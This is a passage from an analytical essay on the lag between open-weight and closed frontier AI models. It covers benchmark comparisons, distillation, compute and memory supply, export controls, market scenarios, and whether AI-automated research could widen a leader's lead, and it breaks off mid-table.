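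*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covered only hacking, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks, which require a long series of correct steps. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. GLM-5.2 also cost less than the model it matched on the short tasks, at about $6 per solved task compared with $15.

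Later in the year, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added results for hacking and for a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
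| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The lag gives people who defend computer systems a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. But a model that trails the best can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

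### Why the figures disagree

Part of the difference comes from how strictly researchers define catching up. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch applied a stricter rule, requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag in 2026 rose from four months to six.

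The gap in points supports the longer figure. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can train for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. Across 17 tests in the spring of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones.

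How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models also depends on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it matched closed models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI put the gap at eight months. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 per cent on three public mathematics tests. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent.

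Training for the test may not fully explain why open models do worse on private tests than on public ones. An easy test can't separate two models that both score close to 100 per cent, and the private tests also happen to demand longer and less familiar work. But Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.7 at programming, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released six months earlier.

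Some testing errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often avoid the developer's own service and rent an open model from another company, but that company may run it badly. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score early through luck. Bad hosting probably does not explain CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented machines it controlled and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one test. AISI thought it had slightly underrated open models because it had not tried to maximise their performance.

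How far open models trail closed ones may depend on the task. In Mozilla's comparison, the open model Kimi K3 ranked first at building the visible parts of websites and was half a point behind the best closed model on command-line tasks. In professional work graded by experts, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, so Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Closed models also seem much better with very long documents. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 per cent.

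None of these lags counts models that a laboratory keeps to itself, so the real lead may be longer.

### Whether the lag is growing

The average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from three months to four, which suggests that open models are slipping slightly further behind. Mozilla found the opposite when it fitted trends to data from METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by the time they take a person. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models were gaining.

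If both of Mozilla's trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Extending the same trends backwards puts open models about nine months behind in September 2025, when Epoch's average gap was three months. The two sources therefore differ on how large the gap was as well as on which way it is moving. They measure different things, since a model can answer many test questions correctly and still fail to finish a long job.

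Neither trend is strong evidence. Epoch's first figure is an average over almost three years and its second over five months, so a rise between them may just reflect a long wait between open releases. The gap in points rose from about 7 to 8, but the plausible range for the later figure was 7 to 11. Epoch's scale also changed. GPT-5 was about 6 points above OpenAI's o3 in Epoch's October 2025 data and less than 3 points above it in its May 2026 data. Mozilla put the gap on Epoch's index at 5 points on 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3.

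Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's results. Any two trend lines with different slopes will cross if extended far enough, so a projected crossing is weak evidence that open models will overtake closed ones.

Other measurements also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. In the comparison of 17 tests, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no clear trend.

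| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

The table lists only selected flagship models and leaves out the weaker releases between them. The evidence suggests that open models' lag has fluctuated between roughly two and ten months, depending on the test.

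AISI warned that past lags might not predict how soon open models would match a sudden jump. It had seen one in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch's October figure puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about March or April. Those dates are too close to the jump to show whether GLM-5.3 had matched it.

### How followers keep up

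A follower can make its own discoveries, reproduce the leader's methods, hire the leader's staff or train on the answers of the leader's models. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined whether these approaches could make up for having much less compute.

A follower can overtake the leader only by making its own discoveries. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running and a cheaper way to train models to reason. It published both, so richer competitors could use them too. Ho notes that many of the most important advances, including the design behind today's language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute for experiments.

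Followers can reproduce a discovery quickly once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But they still had to do their own research to find out which methods worked. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) used much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models.

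Copying also takes time. If a training run lasts three months, as Ho supposes, a developer that learned all of a closed model's methods on the day of its release would still be three months behind. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1, only 64 days after that model appeared, so it had probably done much of the work beforehand.

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but leading laboratories can also hire the best people from the laboratories behind them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

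Leading developers also gain from openness. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

### How much distillation contributes

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, helps followers more than leaders, because the weaker model has more to learn from the stronger one. Laboratories also distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

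Chinese laboratories have used distillation on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training on American models' answers, used partly to make up for restrictions on chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

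DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by training several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from R1. The table compares the models on school competition mathematics (AIME) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
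| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half of it on both tests. Ho estimates that distillation let models reach the same GPQA score with several times less initial training, and that the reduction was far larger on another mathematics test. The reduction depends so much on the test that we can infer little about general ability from either result.

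Evidence on broader ability is limited. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed similar models on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but its developers also used improvements other than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini model does worse on knowledge-heavy tests. From examples like these, Ho guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, but not ten times less.

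A follower doesn't need an enormous number of answers from a leading model to distil it. About 4 billion tokens are enough for R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But answers alone are probably not enough for the hardest work, because a model usually has to practise long tasks and learn from its own mistakes to become good at them. The follower still has to build those practice tasks and pay for the training.

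Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot could not distil that skill from a closed model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that those answers helped K3 do well on general tests, and that it did badly at hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block most answers about advanced attacks. The testing institutes had switched those safeguards off, so they saw abilities in Fable that Moonshot could not have copied.

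This explanation fits the results but is hard to confirm. Closed models had made their large jump only three months earlier, so K3 would have been far behind anyway if it had followed the usual delay. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in hacking but six months behind in general ability. If blocked answers were the main obstacle, GLM-5.2 should have done worse at hacking too, unless Z.ai had found another way to teach it that skill.

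### What a leader can close off

A leading lab can stop publishing its methods, but rivals can still learn from its products what is possible. It has less control over staff who leave, and none over what other researchers discover independently. It can restrict distillation most easily, by closing suspicious accounts or limiting access to its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to do this in 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it became a favourite distillation target for Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

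By late November the restrictions seemed to be having some effect. Reuters reported that Moonshot was finding it harder to get training data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it had started to distil models from Google and Meta (summarised in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型*, 2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late.

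Moonshot's switch shows why one or two companies cannot close this channel alone. If Google's and Meta's models are nearly as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Moonshot loses little by learning from them instead. A late model is weak evidence that restrictions work, because AI companies miss their release dates for many reasons. K3.1 Pro came out before the reported difficulties, so its 64-day lag is also weak evidence of how Moonshot will do without its preferred sources. The lags of the next Chinese flagships will be a better test of whether restrictions work.

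### How to read a steady lag

For more than two years, open models have matched the best public closed models within months. No laboratory has so far kept a publicly released ability to itself for long, because others have quickly imitated it or developed it independently. This counts against predictions that the leader would already be pulling out of reach.

A steady lag does not show that relative power is stable, because the same lag means a larger capability ratio when progress speeds up. Epoch's index gives a rough idea of the effect. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A four-month lag amounts to 2 points at the slower pace and almost 5 at the faster one, although nobody knows how much practical power a point represents.

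A lag also gives little early warning that open models have stopped catching up for good. If every developer of open models had stopped work on 4 November, K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind on 3 December. The halt would look like an ordinary wait for the next release until the wait became unusually long.

If a leading laboratory kept a much stronger model for its own use, developers of open models could not train on its answers, and outside testers could not include it in their comparisons. Open models would gradually catch up with the older closed models still on sale, so the published lag could shrink while the actual lag grew.

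## What a downloaded model does not give its user

Even if anyone could download the world's best model on the day its developer finished it, users would differ greatly in what they could do with it. To get work out of a model, they also need compute, money, private data, skilled staff and customers, which published weights do not provide.

An input that everyone gets for free gives nobody an edge, so the advantage moves to the owners of whatever is still scarce. Manidis and Roberts (2026) give two examples in *The Commanding Heights*: Gutenberg went insolvent, and the great railway fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive. They expect frontier models to become commodities within months, and lasting wealth to go to whoever controls what AI needs to be useful. Two examples don't establish a rule, and some inventors have become very rich, but the reasoning can be checked with simple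 arithmetic.

### The same model with a hundred times the chips

Take two companies that run identical weights, one of them with 100 times as many chips. A simple way to compare them is:

output = model quality × compute^a

The exponent a measures how much extra compute helps. Both companies have models of the same quality, so the larger one produces 100^a times as much as the smaller one.

| How output responds to compute | Larger company's advantage | Work that roughly fits |
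|---|---|---|
| In proportion (a = 1) | 100-fold | Many separate jobs, such as answering customers, reading contracts or checking different programs for flaws |
| With the square root (a = 0.5) | 10-fold | Many attempts at one problem, such as a search for a new drug or proof |
| Not at all (a = 0) | None | One small job, such as diagnosing a diseased plant from a photograph |

Extra compute helps less with a single problem because later attempts often repeat earlier ones, and some steps can't start until others finish. The square root is only an illustration, and the true exponent will vary by task.

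Even a tenfold advantage can decide a contest. If two companies are looking for the same flaw in a program, and the larger one is ten times as likely to find it in any given hour, it will find the flaw first about 91 per cent of the time.

Publishing the weights narrows the gap. Suppose only the larger company had the better model, which did three times as much work per chip as the smaller company's model. If output rises in proportion to compute, publication cuts the larger company's advantage from 300-fold to 100-fold. But any later improvement that both companies download multiplies their outputs equally and leaves the ratio at 100. In Sytsma's model, this remaining difference is the hardware gap, which can widen if the leader spends its extra income on chips.

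### Who has the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and three-quarters of that runs on chips Google designed. These figures leave out some owners and any smuggled chips.

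The companies that build the strongest models often do not own the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where that compute comes from.

| Laboratory | Compute in use, H100 equivalents | Plausible range | Main owners of the hardware |
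|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, but Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories. This counts against the idea that one laboratory is close to cornering the supply, though Epoch AI adds that the top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

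New entrants would need a great deal of money to catch up with the owners. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

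This spending is straining even the richest companies. Over the year to September, the cash the four had left after investment fell by 70 per cent to $62 billion, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. If they have built too much, compute could become cheap, which would benefit small users. But Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms take over their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

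### A free model and an expensive computer

The largest open models are far too big to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. They are divided into 896 groups, called experts, and the model uses only 16 at a time. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) explains that all 896 still have to sit in fast memory, because the model might use any of them next. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which draw almost 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than a normal household supply can provide.

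The costs below come from that article and from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 (2026), in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型*. The two give different estimates for K3.

| Open model | Parameters | Hardware needed | Approximate cost in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 Nvidia H200s | 1.9 million yuan ($270,000) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 Nvidia H200s | 3.8 million yuan ($530,000) |
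| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64 top-end chips | 17–30 million yuan ($2.4–4.2 million) |

Electricity, cooling and the engineers who keep the system running cost extra. In late 2024, a machine able to run the full DeepSeek V3 cost at least about 800,000 yuan. By July 2026, running the strongest open model on one's own hardware therefore cost at least 20 times as much, even though any fixed level of ability had become much cheaper. Users can compress a model to fit a smaller machine, but 字母榜 reports that versions of V3 compressed to fit a gaming card gave poor answers and broke down after a few hundred characters.

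Even a company that buys the recommended cluster for K3 has far less compute than a frontier laboratory. If each chip in that cluster counts as a little over two H100s, OpenAI had about 12,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Under the square-root rule, that is a 110-fold advantage. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research, because OpenAI used about half of its compute that year to serve customers.

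Most users will rent instead. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, about a third of the price of closed models of similar ability, and 快刀青衣 estimates that a small or medium-sized company would spend between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. The lowest estimate of the hardware cost is enough to buy about 160 billion tokens of output at Moonshot's price, so owning the machine makes sense only for very heavy users or those who can't let their data leave their premises. Renters can move to another host, which gives them some protection against depending on a single supplier. But they lose the independence that made open weights attractive as a fallback, because the hosts can raise prices or run out of capacity at the same time.

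Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests that such a shortage was close or had already begun in June. It estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

### The memory shortage

Memory has been especially scarce in 2026. Revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter, while shipments rose by about 4 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

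The largest buyers have reserved much of the future memory supply. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year agreements. Micron has committed more than 75 per cent of its 2027 output and expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). A university or hospital that decides next year to run its own large model will compete for what is left. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, names memory makers as the big winners whichever AI developers succeed.

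The shortage hurts the large companies too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, when total spending will be 50 per cent higher. On those figures, they would spend about 9 per cent less on everything else in 2027 than in 2026. Their compute is therefore growing more slowly than their record budgets, though they can still outbid almost everyone else.

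### How export controls affect open weights

American export controls on advanced chips limit how many copies of a model a Chinese company can run, and how many users or experiments it can support, but they don't stop anyone in China from downloading the model. If the controls left a country with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have, it could do a fifth of the work where output is proportional to compute, and about 45 per cent where output grows with the square root of compute.

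The restrictions on chip sales to China are far from complete. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia and AMD designed special chips for China that comply with the rules, Huawei makes its own, and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. Companies that can get an H200 in China pay about a quarter more than Nvidia's official price, according to 字母榜, though general scarcity may explain some of the difference.

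Chinese developers may therefore give away models that foreign companies are better placed to use. Western hosting companies including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean supported K3 from the day Moonshot published its weights (张, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*). K3 also ran on Huawei's chips from that day, so users in China had an alternative to American hardware. Open release spreads a Chinese model worldwide, but chip controls help determine where most of the computing is done. Countries with neither their own chips nor good access to foreign ones gain least, even though they get the same licence as everyone else.

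### Does openness strengthen the owners of infrastructure?

*Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that even the most open AI systems don't by themselves ensure democratic access or real competition. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) sets out their reasoning. A handful of companies own the computing resources needed to build models and run them at scale. Those companies benefit from economies of scale, control the software that gets the best performance out of the chips, and sell access to everyone else. They can also use the work of outside developers without losing their dominance. This leaves open AI in its current form "primed for corporate capture".

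An invented example shows how a free model can benefit a cloud company. A customer pays $10 for a job done by a closed model. The laboratory keeps $7, and the cloud company gets $3 for the compute. Then an equally good open model appears, and competition between hosts pushes the price down to $3. If customers then order four times as many jobs, the cloud company earns $12 instead of $3, and the laboratory earns nothing.

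The industry's behaviour fits this account. Chip and cloud companies were prominent among the signatories of the July 2026 letter defending open weights, and 张 concludes that computing infrastructure providers are the real beneficiaries of K3's release. Cloud companies also sell other services to AI customers. Amazon's chief executive, whom Fitzgerald quotes, sees a strong link between customers' AI spending and their use of Amazon's ordinary storage, computing and networking.

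But infrastructure owners also earn money from closed models, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Releasing weights openly mainly moves income from the laboratories to the owners of hardware. Whether that concentrates power depends on who would otherwise have had the income. If a single company would have had both the best model and the most chips, free weights would spread power more widely.

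Cheaper models also weaken the argument. Ferreira (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*, describes K3 as almost as good as frontier models but two to three times easier to run, with savings of up to tenfold when users repeatedly send the same material. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given ability is falling fast, so work that needs a data centre today may soon need only one graphics card. Owning more chips then stops mattering for jobs with a natural limit, such as answering a small clinic's letters, but it still matters in open-ended competition, where both sides get the same savings.

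Open Future accepts most of Widder, West and Whittaker's criticism but replies that any alternative to the large technology companies would have to be open too. It wants the European Union to pay for public computing facilities. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, also argues for public compute and describes openness as a tool rather than a cure. Public facilities would address the shortage of computing power, but they would have to compete for chips and memory with companies that spend more than $700 billion a year.

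### Private data and the case for central control

Downloading a model also does not give its user more data to use with it. A shop can use the same model as a national chain, but the chain can give the model sales records from thousands of branches. Until recently, a well-known argument gave reason to doubt that anyone could make full use of so much information. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. He concluded that decisions had to be left to the people on the spot.

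Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, that AI weakens both premises of this argument. It turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, for example by learning from recordings of how skilled employees work. It also lets one decision-maker take in far more information than any person could.

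Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, each with an asset such as a café. Coordination is valuable, but ownership gives a manager a reason to make an effort. If negotiations with headquarters fail, a manager who has learned what the neighbourhood likes can still profit from that knowledge, but only if they own the café. When managers can't pass on their local knowledge, local ownership is always better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

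If the knowledge can move, the result depends on how much headquarters can process. With N similar managers, central ownership produces more in total if:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

K is the number of local assets headquarters can handle. When headquarters coordinates the assets, a manager's extra effort becomes λ times as valuable. α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get alone. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2.

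| Cafés headquarters can handle | Coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If headquarters can't handle every café, central ownership is sure to win only when coordination is extraordinarily valuable. Once AI lets headquarters handle them all, a modest benefit from coordination is enough to guarantee this. Central ownership can sometimes win even when coordination is worth less than these levels.

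American retailing gives some early support for this. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

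These trends began long before modern AI and have other causes, including cheap transport and mergers. They also concern the size of companies rather than how much freedom their local managers have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that the trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions may stay local. AI still handles rare situations poorly, distant controllers can react too slowly, and the law may require a human to decide. Their reasoning can also favour decentralisation, which is the point most relevant to open models. If headquarters' expertise becomes easy to copy, an independent café could download the planning and purchasing skills that used to require a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think centralisation would still prevail where coordination matters a great deal, because the independent café would have the skills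 but not control over the other branches. In trades where each business can work alone, open models might well keep small firms in business.

Centralisation could also affect politics, because large firms can afford more lobbying and those whose AI systems search and summarise the news gain influence over public debate. If local judgement earns less, people may have less reason to invest in education. The chapter treats these as risks that depend on how society holds the firms to account.

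### A supply that depends on a few sponsors

Users keep the weights they have, but open successors near the frontier are scarce too, because only a few companies can afford to train one and give it away. In late 2026 most of the strongest open models came from the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. Open Future noted in 2023 that much of the apparently independent progress in open AI relied on industry's generosity.

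Developers' release decisions follow their commercial interests. A developer may publish weights to attract attention, win customers for its paid service or hurt a competitor, and each of these reasons can disappear. When Alibaba previewed its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 in July 2026, it did not publish the weights but promised to do so later. A developer that takes the lead also has more to lose by giving its best model away, so it may be least willing to publish its weights when they would matter most. Companies can also return to open release, as Meta did in August 2026.

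If the sponsors did stop, the gap would grow quickly. Suppose the best open model is three months behind, and frontier capability doubles every four months. The leader is about 1.7 times as capable as the open model. After a year without open releases, the leader would be more than 13 times as capable. New sponsors might appear, but they would need chips, staff and money from the same limited supply. A publicly funded developer could have steadier motives than a company, though its users would depend on the government that paid for it.

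### Four ways the market could develop

Whether these dependencies lead to concentration depends on how the AI market develops. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four scenarios, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build applications or control distribution |
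| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Largely, except in specialist fields | Low | Companies with private data and expertise in those fields |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading laboratories and large technology companies |

In the first scenario, models resemble off-patent medicines, which many manufacturers can copy cheaply. In the second, they resemble crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but takes enormous capital to extract. Only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of frontier laboratories. Gahntz, a fellow at Mozilla, adds that all four scenarios risk excessive concentration, and that providers of compute and chips win in every one.

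The evidence from 2026 points to different scenarios for different kinds of work. The frontier looks most like Big AI, because customers still pay much more for the best closed models and large models are expensive to train and run. Work that K3 or GLM can already do looks more like Brent Crude AI, since the models are closer to interchangeable but the hardware is still expensive. Falling costs would move more of that work towards Generic AI. If the main sponsors stopped releasing open models, the market would move back towards Big AI.

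Compute providers could benefit in every scenario without any one of them pulling far ahead. Five large companies own most of the compute and compete for customers, and several others make the chips and memory. To pull far ahead, an actor would need both a model that others can't match and privileged access to the hardware. Google comes closest to having both, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on compute providers that also do business with their rivals.

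Gahntz recommends several measures that would help in most of the scenarios, including interoperability requirements, lower costs for switching cloud providers, and public purchasing that supports alternatives. Easier switching would limit what any one provider could demand of a customer, but it would help less during a shortage, when other providers may have no capacity to sell.

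## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

Research on AI does more to determine a laboratory's lead than any other work the laboratory can give its AI, because that research produces better AI.

The feedback loop starts when a laboratory trains a model that can write code, plan experiments and analyse results, which helps its researchers find improvements sooner. Some improvements make the next model more capable, while others let the same model run on less compute, so the laboratory can run more copies. Either way, the laboratory gains research labour, which brings the next improvement forward. Because none of this requires more chips, Davidson and others call the extreme version a software intelligence explosion.

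### When the loop accelerates

Early discoveries are usually the easiest, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on a number that economists call the returns to research:

r = doublings of software capability ÷ doublings of total research effort so far

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's capability doubles the amount of research it does. If r is 1, the next doubling of capability takes twice as much work as the last one, but the laboratory now has twice the labour, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work, so it arrives sooner. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

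The table shows a leader's progress through ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, when the first doubling takes three months. The last column compares the leader with a follower that starts the same loop three months later. In every case, the leader is twice as capable as the follower at the end of the leader's first doubling.

| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's after ten doublings |
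|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6.2 years | 1.15 |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 2 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months | 6 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months | 108 |

So when r is above 1 and the lag stays constant, the capability ratio grows even if every laboratory automates its research equally well and the leader has no secret method or extra chips.

### What Eth and Davidson estimated

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. No laboratory had yet automated all its research, so they relied on the record of human research. Their method estimates r, the number of times a field's algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubled three times while the algorithms became 16 times as efficient (four doublings), r would be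 about 1.3.

Their figures draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Those estimates of r vary by field, and are above 1 for computer vision and below 1 for chess programs. Davidson and Houlden then built a more detailed model, in which r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. They also allowed for the limits of what better software can achieve, and for a thousand researchers working in parallel doing less than a thousand times as much as one. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

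The range for r includes both a rapid explosion and a loop that dies out, so the range alone doesn't establish which would happen. The historical data also come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. If some of the improvement came from the extra compute, the estimates overstate the effect of research effort, and r would be lower in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

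### Experiments need compute

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with a million automated researchers and few chips would have a long queue of untested ideas. How much the shortage of chips matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra compute. If σ is near 0, more of either is useless without more of the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing its experiments better.

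A standard formula gives the speed of research when labour increases L-fold and compute stays the same. This version gives labour and compute equal weight:

speed = (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
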